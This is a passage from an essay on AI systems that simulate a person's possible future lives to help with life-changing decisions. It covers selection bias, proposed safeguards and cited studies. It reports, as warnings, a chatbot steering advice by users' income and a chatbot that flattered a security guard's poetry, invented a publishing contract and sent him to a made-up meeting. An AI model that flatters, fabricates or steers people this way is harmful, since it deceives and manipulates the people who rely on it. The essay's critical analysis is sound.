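Showing Mara the branches still involves weighting them, because she can't get to know a hundred people well, and someone must choose which of them she meets and what she hears about their lives. Suppose she has time for three long conversations. If the operators pick three branch selves at random, she has a 42 per cent chance of never meeting a religious one and only a 22 per cent chance of meeting all three groups. If they pick one from each group, she hears every outlook, but the twenty-five religious branches get as much of her attention as the forty service branches. That again weights the clusters equally, but less obviously, because there is no formula.

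The contents of the conversations matter too. If half the relief workers catch a serious illness and hardly any of the mothers do, showing only successful lives will hide one of the main differences between the two paths. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend showing people several futures by default, making clear that these are hypothetical, and letting people correct an avatar that seems wrong. These protections are sensible, but giving each future equal time doesn't remove bias if the designers have made every future equally happy.

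*Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system much closer to Mara's simulation. It would combine a model of one person's mind with a model of her circumstances to generate perhaps hundreds of possible lives. It would then group similar lives and present a few of them as stories told by the future selves, with a range of probabilities for each. The person would weigh the advantages and disadvantages herself. The proposal is conceptual, and Register and colleagues do not claim to know that anyone can build such a system.

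They think the stories could help someone judge whether the values she would come to hold develop her present ones or break with them. Someone who knows she would be happy in a cult still has good reason not to join if she rejects its values now. She may feel differently about a treatment for severe depression that would also change her outlook. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* similarly suggests that someone could talk to a "digital twin plus parenthood" to become less estranged from the parent she might be, though it acknowledges that this is far from feasible. But familiarity isn't the same as good judgement, since enough friendly conversations might make a cult member seem less strange too.

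Register and colleagues also warn that people could treat detailed forecasts as instructions, or choose differently just to defy them. A commercial system might steer its users towards lives that suited the company. Training data could also steer them unintentionally, by making conventional careers and families look more natural than other lives. Science News describes preliminary research in which a chatbot encouraged hypothetical people with higher incomes to aim high, but advised those with lower incomes to take fewer risks and focus on short-term stability.

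Such influence can be hard to notice. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, uses Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between *opting* for a new life, which means facing it as one's own decision, and being pushed or drifting into it. An AI system that ranks possible futures can leave a person feeling that she has opted when the ranking has largely shaped her choice, even if the system offers her plenty of options. Ji's most extreme case is a security guard in China who wrote poetry. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, promised him a publishing contract it had invented, and sent him to sign it at a meeting it had also invented.

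Mara can reduce the influence of whoever arranges her conversations. Before she meets anyone, she should write down which option she favours and how sure she is. The operators should tell her the size of each group, pick branch selves from each at random, include lives that went badly and randomise the order of the meetings. She can then wait a month before deciding, to see whether her new preference lasts.

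Future experiments could test the same precautions. In the avatar study, participants who met more than one future self chose whom to meet first, so its results can't cleanly separate the effect of order from existing preferences. Researchers could assign the order at random, give some participants less cheerful avatars, and suggest a third option to others without an avatar. A year later, they could ask everyone which option they had taken and whether they regretted it.
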